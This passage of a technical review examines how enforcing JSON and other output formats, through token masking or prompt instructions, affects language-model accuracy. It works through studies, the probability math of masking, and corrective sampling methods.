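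| Model | Reasoning in JSON: no mask | Format | Format and validity | Reasoning in prose: no mask | Format | Format and validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 53.6 | 53.6 | 71.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0 | 35.8 | 43.8 | 42.5 | 42.6 | 56.6 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 53.6 | 53.6 | 63.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 75.6 | 75.6 | 79.6 | 72.0 | 72.0 | 76.4 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 23.1 | 86.7 | 88.9 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 92.8 |
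| Qwen3.5 27B | 90.4 | 92.7 | 93.3 | 93.9 | 94.7 | 95.7 |

When the ten models reasoned in prose, the format constraint changed the score by at most 1.2 points for nine of them. The exception, Qwen3.5 2B, gained 12.9 points. These results support the claim that enforcing a format does no harm, but give little reason to expect it to improve the answers.

The format constraint helped some models much more when they reasoned inside JSON, though part of that gain reflects strict scoring. Nguyen and colleagues rejected a response if the model wrapped its JSON in code-block marks, which many programs accept, or wrote its reasoning before the JSON object. On GSM8K, only 0.2% of Gemma 2 9B's unenforced JSON responses passed this check, and its accuracy was zero. With the format and validity constraints, it scored 86.7%. The model could evidently solve most of the problems, so this is the same parser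 problem Kurt described, except that here it favors enforcement.

The largest gain that Nguyen and colleagues attribute to the validity constraint is 17.4 points, for Llama 3 8B. In one Last Letter response, the model correctly worked out the letters o, y, a and a, but wrote "oya" as its answer. The constraint prevented it from stopping after three letters, so it completed "oyaa". In another response, the constraint changed "H E N E" to "HENE".

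A rule that the answer has exactly four letters gives the constrained side information that the prompt does not state, although the model could infer it by counting the names. The comparison was therefore not quite even. Developers often know such things, for example that an order number has eight digits, and can reasonably use them. But the gain does not show that a format leaves reasoning intact. A program that knew the rule could also have removed the spaces from "H E N E", or rejected "oya" and asked again.

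In one of their smaller experiments, masking alone lowered accuracy. Four Qwen models labeled film reviews as "Positive" or "Negative", and restricting the output to those two words hardly changed accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues then blocked both words and allowed only substitutes such as "Good" and "Disappointing", while the prompt still asked for the original labels. Accuracy fell by 5.6 to 9.2 points compared with no mask. They see promise for filtering prohibited content, since the models still labeled most reviews correctly. Their claim that masking is harmless doesn't cover this experiment, because the claim assumes that the mask permits the answer the prompt requests. Developers can break that assumption by accident, such as by renaming the values of a closed-choice field and forgetting to update the prompt.

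Reasoning constraints had mixed effects. On GSM8K, forcing the opening phrase changed scores by between −0.3 and +2.5 points. On the 2026 AIME problems, three models gained one to three points, but Qwen3.5 4B fell from 62.2% to 55.6%. Scores varied by two to six points between runs, so the smaller differences may be noise. Nguyen and colleagues point out that developers would need to know in advance which reasoning patterns lead to correct answers, but usually don't.

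The same experiments provide strong evidence that reasoning inside JSON can be worse than reasoning in prose. With both the format and validity constraints applied, JSON reasoning scored lower in 27 of 29 comparisons across GSM8K, Last Letter and a harder version of Last Letter with eight names. The gap was under three points on both Last Letter tasks for Qwen3.5 27B, the largest model, but 69 points on the original task for Llama 3 8B.

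Nguyen and colleagues do not dispute this loss, but they attribute it to the prompt and the requested format instead of the mask. Lee and colleagues do the same. Their models averaged 61.5% in free-form answers, 57.3% when the prompt requested a format, and 55.7% when software also enforced it. A developer who needs the reasoning itself in JSON may lose accuracy whether or not software enforces the format.

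### Prose against a matching request for JSON

Using the same request for JSON with and without the mask isolates the mask's effect, but it doesn't show whether the request itself does harm compared with an equally good prose prompt. *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, by researchers at American Express, tests this with GPT-4o. All the prompts ask for reasoning and a final answer, whether in prose, JSON, XML or YAML. Nothing enforces the format in the main tests, so they provide little evidence about masking.

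The researchers call their method causal inference. They set the format themselves and gave the model the same questions each time, so they could attribute a reliable difference in accuracy to the format. They also varied the role the prompt gave the model, from the usual expert to a chef, detective, judge or artist, in case a format mattered only with certain instructions.

For each role, they applied McNemar's test, which considers only the questions that the model answered correctly in just one of the two formats. If the format makes no difference, the two kinds of disagreement should be about equally common. They combined the results for the five roles into a single p-value, which measures how surprising the differences would be if the format had no effect. They tested the effect of the role in a similar way, then classified each case by whether the format, the role, both or neither had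 a significant effect. Where both did, they also tested for a statistical link between format and role among answers that were equally right or wrong.

The finding of no causal effect in 43 of 48 scenarios sounds more extensive than it is. There are eight datasets and three formats, which makes 24 combinations, and the researchers count each one twice, at significance thresholds of 5% and 10%. The format had an effect in three combinations:

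- JSON lowered accuracy on Shuffled Objects from 99.2% to 96.5%.
- YAML raised accuracy on Last Letter from 94.0% to 97.7%.
- YAML lowered accuracy on a test of whether computer code will compile from 83.1% to 79.1%, which counts only at the 10% threshold.

At that threshold, 24 tests would produce two or three false positives on average even if the format never mattered, so these three effects could be due to chance.

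The format may still have had an effect in the other results, because a test on a small dataset can miss a substantial one. Suppose a model answers 200 questions, and 12 are right only in prose while four are right only in JSON. Accuracy is four percentage points lower in JSON, but the p-value is about 0.08, so this would not count as an effect at the 5% threshold. Combining the five roles helps only somewhat, because they all use the same questions. One dataset, on running computer networks, has only 40 questions. GPT-4o's accuracy there was 25% in prose and 33% in JSON, and the study classifies this eight-point difference as no effect. The findings make a large loss unlikely for GPT-4o on the bigger datasets with this simple two-field format, but they cannot exclude a loss of a few points.

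The findings also don't carry over to every later model. GPT-4.1, the successor to GPT-4o, dropped from 98.5% in prose to 85.9% in JSON on Shuffled Objects, which is far too large a difference to be chance. OpenAI's o3, which uses hidden reasoning, showed no significant effect of format. That fits the idea that hidden reasoning protects a model from the format, but the researchers tested o3 on only three datasets. On one of them, o3 scored close to 100% in every format, and another was the set with only 40 questions.

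Smaller models were more sensitive to format. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on 200 GSM8K problems fell from 83.6% in prose to 58.6% in JSON. The drop was just as large on the problems where the model always produced valid JSON, so unreadable output does not explain it. Phi-3.5 mini lost 17 points, but most of that loss disappeared when the researchers excluded problems with invalid output.

Geng and colleagues tested the same Llama model on GSM8K. With their JSON prompt, which included solved examples, it scored 80.1% without enforcement, more than 20 points higher than in the American Express test and close to its prose score there. The comparison is rough, because the two teams used different sets of problems and the American Express average includes the chef and the other odd roles. But neither team masked the output in these runs, and both asked for a reasoning field and an answer field, so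 the rest of the prompt is the most likely reason for the gap. That supports Kurt's first objection better than Kurt's own rerun does.

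## What token masking does to the model's probabilities

Kurt's argument depends on the premise that masking doesn't harm an answer that would have parsed without it. Simple probability is enough to check this premise, and Nguyen and colleagues derive a version of it from the masking formula. Their proof leaves open the possibility that masking changes which valid answer is most likely.

### Why a valid answer never becomes less likely

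At each step, masking divides the probability of an allowed token by $Z_t$, the total probability the model gave to all the allowed tokens. The probability of a whole answer is a product of these steps, so the divisors multiply too. For any complete answer $y$ that fits the format:

$$P_C(y \mid x) = \frac{P(y \mid x)}{\prod_{t=1}^{T} Z_t}$$

No $Z_t$ can be greater than one, so neither can their product, and dividing by it can't make the answer less likely.

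In the spider example, the allowed tokens had a total probability of 0.30 at the first step and 0.55 at the number. Suppose the model was certain of every other token in `{"value":8}`. Without a mask, it would write this object with probability 0.12 × 0.50 = 0.06. With the mask, the probability is 0.06 / (0.30 × 0.55), or about 0.36. If the mask had removed nothing, both divisors would have been 1 and the probability would have stayed at 0.06.

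The proof covers random sampling, but in most of the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, the model always took the most probable token. A similar argument covers that case. If the model's unmasked answer fits the format, every token in it was allowed and was the most probable, so the mask does not change the answer.

### The conditions

The proof compares two runs with the same prompt and the same reasoning, in which the mask applies only to the answer, so it doesn't cover comparisons between JSON and prose, where the prompts differ. If the model reasons inside the JSON object, the mask affects the reasoning too. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the effect then can't be determined in general, because a constraint may remove good reasoning along with bad. The formula still holds for the complete output, including the reasoning, so a loss can come only from correct outputs that the schema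 forbids, for example because their reasoning exceeds a length limit.

The guarantee also requires that the correct answer fit the format and that a correct answer in any other form count as wrong. Whether this is reasonable depends on the program that reads the answer. For example, if the grammar forbids code-block marks around the JSON but the program would have accepted them, the mask removes usable answers and the guarantee no longer applies. Nguyen and colleagues advise developers to write schemas that allow every format they would consider correct.

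Ray's arithmetic problems show how much this condition matters. Enforcement slightly raised the share of answers that were both right and in valid JSON, as the formula predicts, but it also removed right answers in other forms, which were far more common.

The formula can also help locate a fault. In Ray's calendar test, enforcing the format nearly halved accuracy, although the model's unenforced answers were already valid JSON. A mask that allowed those answers could not have caused such a drop. Either the grammar rejected some correct answers in the form the model would have written them, perhaps because of a difference as small as a space, or the two runs differed in more than the mask.

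Masking doesn't guarantee that the model finishes its answer, either. The usual engines allow a token if a valid answer of any length could follow it, as Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*. A model can keep opening braces, each of which is allowed, and reach its length limit before closing any. In their test of JSON tool calls with a 128-token limit, ordinary masking produced valid output about 95% of the time. Blocking every token that could not lead to a complete answer within the limit raised this to 100%. Ordinary masking made generation 8% slower than no constraint, and the stricter masking made it 10% slower.

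### How masking can reverse the order of two answers

Suppose a format has only two valid answers, AB and CD, each two tokens long. The model starts with A 60% of the time and with C 40% of the time. It continues with B 10% of the time after A, and with D 90% of the time after C. Without a constraint, it writes AB with probability 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and CD with probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. The remaining 0.58 goes to invalid answers.

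Rejection sampling produces only valid answers by letting the model write complete answers without a mask and discarding those that break the format. CD then remains six times as likely as AB. Masking changes this ratio. At the first step the mask removes nothing, because A and C can both lead to a valid answer, so 60% of answers start with A. After A, the mask leaves B as the only option, so all of these answers become AB.

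| Answer | No constraint | Rejection sampling | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 6% | 14% | 60% |
| CD | 36% | 86% | 40% |
| Anything else | 58% | 0% | 0% |

Masking has made both valid answers more likely, as the proof requires, but AB is now ahead of CD. *AdapTrack* (2025) gives a general formula for the odds between two valid answers $y$ and $y'$:

$$\frac{P_C(y)}{P_C(y')} = \frac{P(y)}{P(y')} \cdot \frac{\prod_t Z_t(y')}{\prod_t Z_t(y)}$$

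In the example, this is (0.06 / 0.36) × (0.9 / 0.1) = 1.5, or 60 to 40. Masking most boosts the answers that the model was least likely to complete validly. It multiplied AB's probability by nine times as much as CD's, which outweighed the model's six-to-one preference for CD. If the model always takes the most probable token, it starts with A, has to continue with B, and never writes CD.

Whether this does any harm depends on what the mask removed. Suppose the question is whether a drug is safe for children, A is "Yes", C is "No", and B and D are closing quotation marks. If the model usually follows "Yes" with ", it is", the mask has removed only another wording of the same answer. The 60% for "Yes" under masking is then closer to how often the unconstrained model answers yes than the 14% under rejection sampling.

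If the model usually continues with "Yes, but only above the age of 12", the mask turns a qualified answer into an unqualified one. Rejection sampling would mostly return "No", which also misrepresents the model's answer. A confidence score computed after masking would hide the problem, because masking gives the closing quotation mark a probability of 100%. The calculation shows how much probability the mask removed, but not whether the removed text contained correct answers, hedges or mistakes.

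### Keeping the model's own preferences

In *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this distortion with Mixtral, an open-weight model. When they asked it for a string of zeros and ones ending in 1, it complied about 90% of the time. When they used masking to enforce a grammar that allowed only 00000 and the 16 five-digit strings that start with 1, only 30% of the outputs ended in 1. The model started with 0 about half the time, and the mask then forced it to write 00000. In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) work out the same example for a model that assigns every string the same probability. Masking gives 00000 a probability of 1/2, when it should be 1/17.

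Grammar-aligned decoding, as Park and colleagues define it, should produce only valid outputs and keep the relative probabilities that the model gave them. In the AB and CD example, that means 14% and 86%. To achieve this one token at a time, the sampler would have to weight each token by $c$, the probability that the model would go on to complete a valid answer if nothing constrained it:

$$Q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \propto p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \cdot c(y_{\le t})$$

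After A, $c$ is 0.1, and after C it is 0.9. The weights for the first token are therefore 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 for A and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for C, which are in the right proportions. Ordinary masking in effect sets $c$ to one whenever a valid ending exists, however unlikely that ending is.

Calculating $c$ exactly is impractical for real formats because it requires summing the probabilities of all valid continuations. The model's probability for each token depends on all the text before it, so there is no general way to reuse calculations from one continuation for another, even where the grammar's rules would allow it.

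Rejection sampling avoids this calculation, but it can take many attempts. The average number is one divided by the share of answers that are valid, or about 2.4 in the example. It would have been far higher in *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, where Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B to write test files for a database program and only two of 500 fit their grammar.

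### Three ways to approximate it

Park and colleagues' method, adaptive sampling, estimates $c$ from earlier samples. Suppose the first sample, drawn with ordinary masking, is AB. The sampler records that valid tokens had only 10% of the probability after A, and lowers its estimate of $c$ there from 1 to 0.1. For the next sample, A's weight drops from 0.6 to 0.06 while C's stays at 0.4, so the chance of starting with A falls from 60% to 13%. Once the sampler has also drawn CD, it corrects its estimate for C to 0.9 and reaches the exact proportions.

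Real grammars have far more paths to explore, so this can be very slow. Park and colleagues drew 2,000 samples per problem from Mistral 7B on tasks that included writing short programs. On one problem, adaptive sampling produced a correct program 1,588 times and masking 12 times. On another, which asked for a function that turns names into initials, adaptive sampling was right 69 times and masking 363 times, because masking's bias happened to favor the most likely output. Overall, they found no strong effect on performance.

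Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues instead use a Markov chain, a random process in which each state depends only on the one before it. The chain starts with an answer generated under the mask, cuts it at a random point and generates a new ending, also under the mask. It then keeps either the old version or the new one, based on the probability the model assigns to each and how often masking would propose it.

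The simplest variant rewrites the whole answer at every step. The probability of accepting the new answer is the product of its $Z_t$ values divided by the product for the old answer, capped at one. The chain therefore always accepts a move from AB to CD, but accepts a move from CD to AB only one time in nine. The probability of AB falls from 60% to 39% after one step, 27% after two and about 14% after ten.

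These researchers use KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, to measure how close a method comes to the target. After ten steps on a set of program-writing problems, their three variants had divergences 2.1 to 5.1 times lower than masking. They also gave their database test files to a fuzzer, a program that looks for bugs by running software on many varied inputs. With the best variant's files, the fuzzer reached 33.7% of the branches in the database program's code, compared with 28.3% for files from ordinary masking. Among the three variants, however, those closer to the target distribution reached slightly fewer branches.

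*Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) uses sequential Monte Carlo to generate several answers in parallel. At each step, the method extends every unfinished answer by one token under the mask and multiplies that answer's weight by $Z_t$. From time to time, it copies answers with high weights and drops those with low weights. With ten answers in the AB and CD example, about six start with A and four with C. After the second token, each AB has a weight of 0.1 and each CD a weight of 0.9. The weights total 0.6 for AB and 3.6 for CD, which again gives 14% and 86%.

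Loula and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on turning questions into database queries. It got 53.1% right without masking, 55.9% with masking, and 59.7% when they also weighted ten answers to correct the bias from masking. Copying and dropping answers during generation did not improve accuracy on this task. On a planning task, the weights made no significant difference. They call the gains from the correction modest compared with those from other parts of their system, such as running a partial program to check for errors. They suggest masking may distort output less on tasks like these than in natural language.

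These methods are not yet standard. As far as Dang and colleagues know, Outlines, XGrammar and OpenAI's service all use ordinary masking. One obstacle is the extra computation, because most of the corrections generate several answers for each one they return. Özgü and colleagues found that adaptive sampling took about 84 minutes to produce a single sample on a full grammar for database queries.

They instead train a small model once for each grammar. It learns from 1,000 unconstrained outputs to predict $c$ from the engine's current place in the grammar. Across 14 grammars for short logical expressions, this gave a KL divergence from the target four to five times lower than masking on average, and took at most 1.25 times as long. They did not measure whether the answers were right. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues, 2025) accepts some distortion to reduce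 computation, while *GrammarRL* (2026) trains the language model itself, using rewards for complete outputs generated under the grammar.

### When the mask forces unusual tokens

The no-harm formula applies to sequences of tokens, but the same text can often be split into tokens in several ways. A single token, `},`, may contain a closing brace and the comma after it, which a grammar treats as two units. An engine that checks only one unit at a time will block this token even though the text is legal. The model can still write `}` and then `,`, but it would rarely do so without the constraint, and the unusual split can affect what it writes next.

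*Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (Beurer-Kellner, Fischer and Vechev, 2024) measured how token masking affects accuracy on GSM8K problems with answers in JSON. Mistral 7B solved 41.5% without a constraint, 30.8% with an engine that blocked tokens spanning two units of the grammar, and 41.8% with an engine that allowed them. Llama 2 13B fell from 15.5% to zero with the first engine and scored 15.7% with the second. Both engines enforced the same grammar, so these losses came from how the first engine handled tokens rather than from the format.

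Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call a constrained decoding method minimally invasive if it can still produce every valid output the model could produce without constraints. The no-harm proof depends on this property because it assumes the mask leaves the correct token sequence available. Some engines have it. In the later tests by Geng and colleagues, none of the four engines lowered the score on GSM8K. However, *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) reports that existing tools often crashed or produced incorrect outputs.

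Similar problems arise when software inserts fixed text, such as a field name, instead of having the model generate it. This saves time, but it can split the text into different tokens than the model would. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found that Mistral 7B solved 34.5% of the GSM8K problems with a fixed template of this kind and 40.3% with flexible spacing and layout.

The point where inserted text ends can also cause errors. *Are you going to finish that?* (2026) found that the model's next-token predictions become distorted when the preceding text stops partway through what would normally be one token. Token healing, which Guidance uses at such points, had effects ranging from a loss of 6.3 percentage points in accuracy to a gain of 5.6. Sampling by bytes instead of tokens solved the problem, with 100% accuracy in all three domains tested.

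## Whether the loss comes from the instruction or the decoder

A developer who needs JSON usually asks for it in the prompt and also has software enforce it. A better engine or a corrected sampling method might restore accuracy lost to enforcement, but would help little if the request caused the loss, because the request changes how the model writes before the mask removes any tokens. Lee and colleagues designed *The Format Tax* to separate the effects of the request and enforcement by switching them on one at a time.

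### The experiment

The study tested six open-weight models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, and four models available only as a paid service. Each model answered in prose and in four formats: JSON, XML, Markdown (a light markup for headings and lists) and LaTeX (a typesetting language for mathematics). Three of the four tasks test reasoning. MATH-500 contains competition math problems, GPQA contains graduate-level science questions with four options, and ZebraLogic contains puzzles in which the model uses clues to work out who has which attribute. The fourth task, WritingBench, tests open-ended writing, which another model grades.

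Each format for the math problems had one field for reasoning and one for the answer. The prompt explained the format with a grammar, two solved examples, or both, and the researchers tested each prompt with and without masking. They turned off hidden reasoning for the main comparison.

For the six open-weight models, 76 of 144 comparisons with prose showed a significant difference, and 72 of those were losses. Chance alone would produce three or four losses in that many tests. To find the source, Lee and colleagues then tested 72 combinations of model, reasoning task and format, and found a loss in 39. The instruction alone caused 24 of these losses, masking alone caused three, and both contributed to the other 12, so 36 of the 39 combinations already showed a loss before any masking. They found that the instruction lowered scores by an average of 3.9 points and masking lowered them by a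 further 1.6.

Averaging each model's accuracy over the three reasoning tasks gives a similar split, in percent:

| Model | Prose | Format requested | Format requested and enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 67.1 | 61.3 | 59.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.6 | 55.9 | 53.8 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 72.7 | 71.8 | 70.4 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 67.7 | 64.2 | 61.0 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 42.9 | 39.5 | 38.1 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2 | 51.3 | 51.9 |
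| Average | 61.5 | 57.3 | 55.7 |

On these averages, a developer who kept the format request but turned off enforcement would recover 1.6 of the 5.8 points lost, but nearly half of the outputs would no longer be valid.

Lee and colleagues found that most of the loss remained when they counted right answers that broke the format. When they extracted the MATH-500 answers with fixed rules, the average loss was 10.1 points. With a language model as the judge, it was 6.6 points, so about a third of the apparent loss came from answers that the rules could not read. The judge accepted 10.5% of the Markdown answers after the rules had rejected them, but only 3.3% of the prose answers. These results support Kurt's complaint about scoring.

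The count of 36 cases against three overstates how much larger the instruction's effect is than masking's. When the format changed, the answers to roughly a quarter of the questions switched between right and wrong. With that much variation, a test on 500 questions detects only differences of about four points or more, so a masking effect that averages 1.6 points would seldom reach significance even if it were present in every case. The average effects are a better guide, and the instruction's is two to three times as large as masking's.

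"Instruction" also covers everything else added to the prompt with the format request, including the grammar and the examples. Fan's long prose prompt lowered two models' accuracy without asking for any special format, so some of the loss that Lee and colleagues attribute to the format request may come from the longer prompt.

### Large effects behind a small average

Masking lowers accuracy much more in some cases than it does on average. The next table shows how many percentage points of accuracy five of the models lost on MATH-500 when they answered in JSON, averaged over the three prompts.

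| Model | Loss when requested | Loss when also enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 6.8 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 9.1 | 15.6 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 6.3 | 9.8 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 4.7 | 3.9 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.9 | 0.9 |

For Qwen3 32B, masking nearly doubled the loss. SmolLM3 had the largest increase. With the prompt that gave only examples, it lost 4.0 points without masking and 24.2 with masking. A developer who uses one of these models for math in JSON could reasonably attribute the loss as much to the decoder as to the prompt.

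Masking also produced large gains in some cases. When Nemotron was given only examples and answered the math problems in XML, it scored 44.9 points below prose without masking, but only 1.9 below with masking. The average of −1.6 therefore combines large gains from masking with large losses.

The largest drop in accuracy was in OpenAI's commercial model gpt-5.4-nano. It stayed near its prose score when the prompt only requested a format and when software enforced JSON. Enforcing XML cut its accuracy by 59 points, and enforcing LaTeX cut it by 28. The model filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of doing the calculation, and its responses shrank from 130–200 tokens to 50–90. With the same XML prompt and grammar, the older gpt-5-nano scored 86.7%, while gpt-5.4-nano scored 29.5%. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained the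 newer model to produce structured output mainly in JSON.

These losses are compatible with the proof that masking never makes a valid answer less likely. The scoring also counted correct answers in outputs that broke the format, and masking prevents those outputs.

One later experiment reaches the opposite conclusion about the split. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran three models on 200 GSM8K problems, five times each, with hidden reasoning turned off:

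| Model | Prose | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% |

Requesting JSON raised the scores of two of the three models, while enforcing it lowered the scores of all three. Verma concludes that the decoder causes the loss, but treats the enforced gpt-oss result as too noisy to rely on. The remaining losses are 1.2 points for Qwen and 25.3 for Llama, so the conclusion depends almost entirely on Llama.

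Llama's 25-point loss is unlikely to be a general effect of masking. Geng and colleagues tested the same model, which started from almost the same GSM8K score when they only requested JSON, and all four engines raised that score slightly. The difference could come from the schema, the engine's settings, or reasoning steps that Llama wrote outside the JSON object when it was free to. Verma's advice to test the exact combination of model, schema and engine before deployment applies in each case.

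In *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026), Janghoon Lee, who did not work on *The Format Tax*, points out a flaw in all these comparisons. A grammar restricts which tokens the model can write and also determines where the output stops, so comparing masked with unmasked output combines the two effects.

To separate the effect of a length limit from that of a decoding mask, Janghoon Lee gave small Qwen3 models a request and ten tools, and asked for the name of a suitable tool or "None". In the first condition, the model could write up to 256 tokens. In the second, software cut it off at the end of the first line. In the third, the model again had one line, but a mask allowed only the ten names and "None". On Korean requests that no tool could handle, the one-line limit lowered the smallest model's accuracy by 20.0 points, and adding the mask raised it by 19.5. Comparing only the first and third conditions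 would have shown a change of −0.5 points and hidden both effects.

Much of the improvement from the mask came from making answers readable. Across all the models, the mask turned 698 wrong responses into correct refusals to pick a tool, and 545 of those responses had contained no readable answer without the mask.

This applies less directly to *The Format Tax*, where the model had up to 8,192 tokens and a field to reason in. But a grammar still ends the output when the object closes, so the 1.6 points probably include some loss from stopping early. Lee and colleagues warn against applying their results to tool calls, where a grammar can restrict which answers the model can give as well as how it writes them.

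### Whether shorter working explains the loss

Lee and colleagues think a request for JSON makes a model worse at mathematics by making it write out less of its working, since most of the structured answers were shorter than the prose ones. They divided the pairs of answers into ten groups by the difference in length, and measured how often the model got a question right in prose but wrong in the required format. This happened least where the two answers were about equally long, and more than 40% of the time where the format had changed the length most.

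The curve looked nearly the same with and without masking, and the overall rates were close, at 25.9% and 24.1%. That fits the view that the model's response to the request matters more than the mask.

The curve is weaker evidence that shortening causes the mistakes. The error rate also rose when the structured answer was much longer than the prose one, and missing reasoning steps cannot explain that increase. Question difficulty could explain both increases. On a hard problem, a model may write a short solution on one attempt and a long one on the next, and get only one of them right. The researchers sampled one answer per question in each condition, so two prose answers to the same hard problem would often differ in both length and correctness. Comparing two sets of prose answers to the same questions would show how much of the curve appears even when the format stays the same.

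Most of the changes also cancel out. If 24.1% of the questions answered correctly in prose became wrong, that alone would have lowered accuracy by about 15 points. Accuracy fell by only about four, so the format must have turned roughly 11 wrong answers per 100 questions into right ones. The curve counts only the changes from right to wrong, so it measures how unstable the answers were more than how much the format harmed them. It shows that errors correlate with length but doesn't establish the cause.

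Experiments that deliberately vary response length or format have mixed results. In one of Fan's tests, GPT-4o mini used 752 tokens per hard math problem in prose and solved 60%. In JSON mode with no schema, it used 436 tokens and solved 51%, though that difference could be due to chance. With the long schema, it used 852 tokens, more than in prose, but solved 34%. Some of those tokens went to field names and restating the problem, so a long response can still contain little useful working.

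Fan also examined 81 problems that three models had solved in prose but missed with the long schema. In 30 of them the model left out reasoning, as the length explanation predicts. In another 22 it made arithmetic errors, and in 21 it took the wrong approach. Claude Haiku 4.5 accounted for 20 of the 30 omissions, and the token limit had cut off many of its responses. GPT-4o omitted reasoning in only two of its 21 failures and made arithmetic errors in 12. Missing steps therefore explain a larger share of the failures for some models than for others.

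More reasoning doesn't always help, either. *Brief Is Better* (2026) varied how many tokens of reasoning a model could write before a JSON function call. Accuracy peaked at 32 tokens and fell with longer reasoning. To test whether the model was losing track of the format, the researchers repeated the format instruction just before the answer. The peak stayed at 32 tokens, and at 256 tokens the reminder lowered accuracy. Choosing a function takes fewer steps than competition mathematics, so the best reasoning length is probably much longer for the problems Lee and colleagues used.

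For tasks that need little reasoning, the names used in a notation can matter more than its length. In *Parsed, Plausible, Wrong* (2026), small models translated sentences into several formal notations. They scored slightly higher with longer notations in all ten combinations of model and data size, but the trend was clear in only one. Shortening only the names of one notation's building blocks lowered a Qwen model's score by 10.6 points. The model did just as well with a different notation half as long as the original as it did with the original.

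Shortened working is thus still a plausible explanation for the loss on problems with many steps, particularly where a model skips steps to fill in the next field. Confirming this would require holding the format fixed, varying how much working the model writes inside it, and checking whether the gap between formatted and prose answers closes.

### Writing, and tasks where structure helped

GPT-5.2, which graded WritingBench, also rated the open-weight models' writing lower when a format was required. Missing intermediate reasoning doesn't explain this well, because hidden reasoning removed most of the loss on the reasoning tasks but did not close the gap on writing and sometimes widened it. The format may instead affect the text itself. For example, a model writing a story inside a JSON string has to escape every line break and quotation mark.

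Structure helped in a few cases, which Lee and colleagues traced to several causes. Two of these causes reflect poor prose answers more than any benefit of a format. SmolLM3 scored 22.9% on GPQA in prose, below the 25% expected from random guessing, so almost any change could raise its score. When answering in prose, OLMo 3.1 32B guessed without reasoning on 16% of the logic puzzles. A format with a reasoning field prevented this. When the researchers excluded those guesses, three of the model's four gains disappeared or became losses. The guesses also explain why this model's loss from the instruction is so small in the first table.

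Nemotron's gains look more like a real improvement in method. When it answered logic puzzles in prose, it tended to start with a table and fill it in before working through the clues, which committed it to early mistakes. JSON gave it a field to reason in first, and its score rose by seven to nine points. With one of the XML prompts, the reasoning tag led it to write more than 2,000 tokens of working, compared with a median of 160 for its prose answers, and accuracy rose by 20.5 points. But the same prompt produced the 44.9-point loss on mathematics.

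Two commercial models, gpt-5.4-nano and xAI's grok-4.1-fast, also gained 4 to 13 points on the logic puzzles. The researchers checked 100 of these improvements for each model by hand and found that most of the prose failures were real reasoning errors, so the scoring had not created the gains. Neither model improved on mathematics or science.

### Which models still lose accuracy

All six open-weight models in *The Format Tax* lost accuracy on average. The closed models Claude Haiku 4.5 and grok-4.1-fast lost little or nothing, and so did gpt-5.4-nano as long as XML or LaTeX was not enforced.

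The comparison can't show that keeping a model's weights private reduces the loss. The companies may have trained these models specifically on structured output, or the models may be larger. Lee and colleagues did not test open-weight models above 32 billion parameters, and they caution that four commercial models are too few for a general claim. Qwen3.5 27B, a newer open-weight model, also lost little on Last Letter in tests by Nguyen and colleagues.

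*The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) gives another reason to doubt a simple divide between open and closed models. It measured how often 21 models put the correct values into JSON fields, but had no prose condition for comparison. The open-weight Qwen3.5-35B scored 80.1%, slightly ahead of every closed model tested, including GPT-5.4 (79.8%) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (77.9%). GPT-5.4 was less than two points better than GPT-4.1. Closed models may lose less when they switch from prose to JSON, but they had no general advantage at getting the values right.

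Closed models also differ in how they react. In the tool-selection experiment by Somma and colleagues, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored over 80% with both structured calls and the plain-language list, while a Claude Sonnet model scored 18.8% with structured calls. This difference is better evidence of how familiar each model is with a particular interface than of harm from answering in a format other than prose.

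The schema can determine whether a closed model loses accuracy. Lee and colleagues found almost no loss for Claude Haiku 4.5. This is compatible with the large drop Fan measured, because Fan used an elaborate schema and a tight token limit. When the schema had only one reasoning field, Haiku solved 90.3% of Fan's problems, compared with 86.0% in prose.

Fan's other measurements suggest that some models are less vulnerable because they need less written working to reach an answer, so a format has less to displace. On 77 hard math problems that both models solved in prose, Claude Sonnet 4.6 needed a median of 94 tokens and Haiku needed 665.

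Even so, strong closed models may lose a few points when the questions are hard enough. Besides the drop on AIME, Claude Opus 4.7 lost four points on 198 GPQA questions when it had to use Fan's long schema. It answered 17 questions correctly only in prose and nine only in JSON. The AIME and GPQA drops are statistically significant only when combined (p = 0.024), and Fan decided to combine them after seeing the data. On 500 even harder math problems, which Opus mostly failed in any format, it answered 41 correctly only in prose and 40 only in JSON. These tests did not use masking, so any loss came from the instruction.

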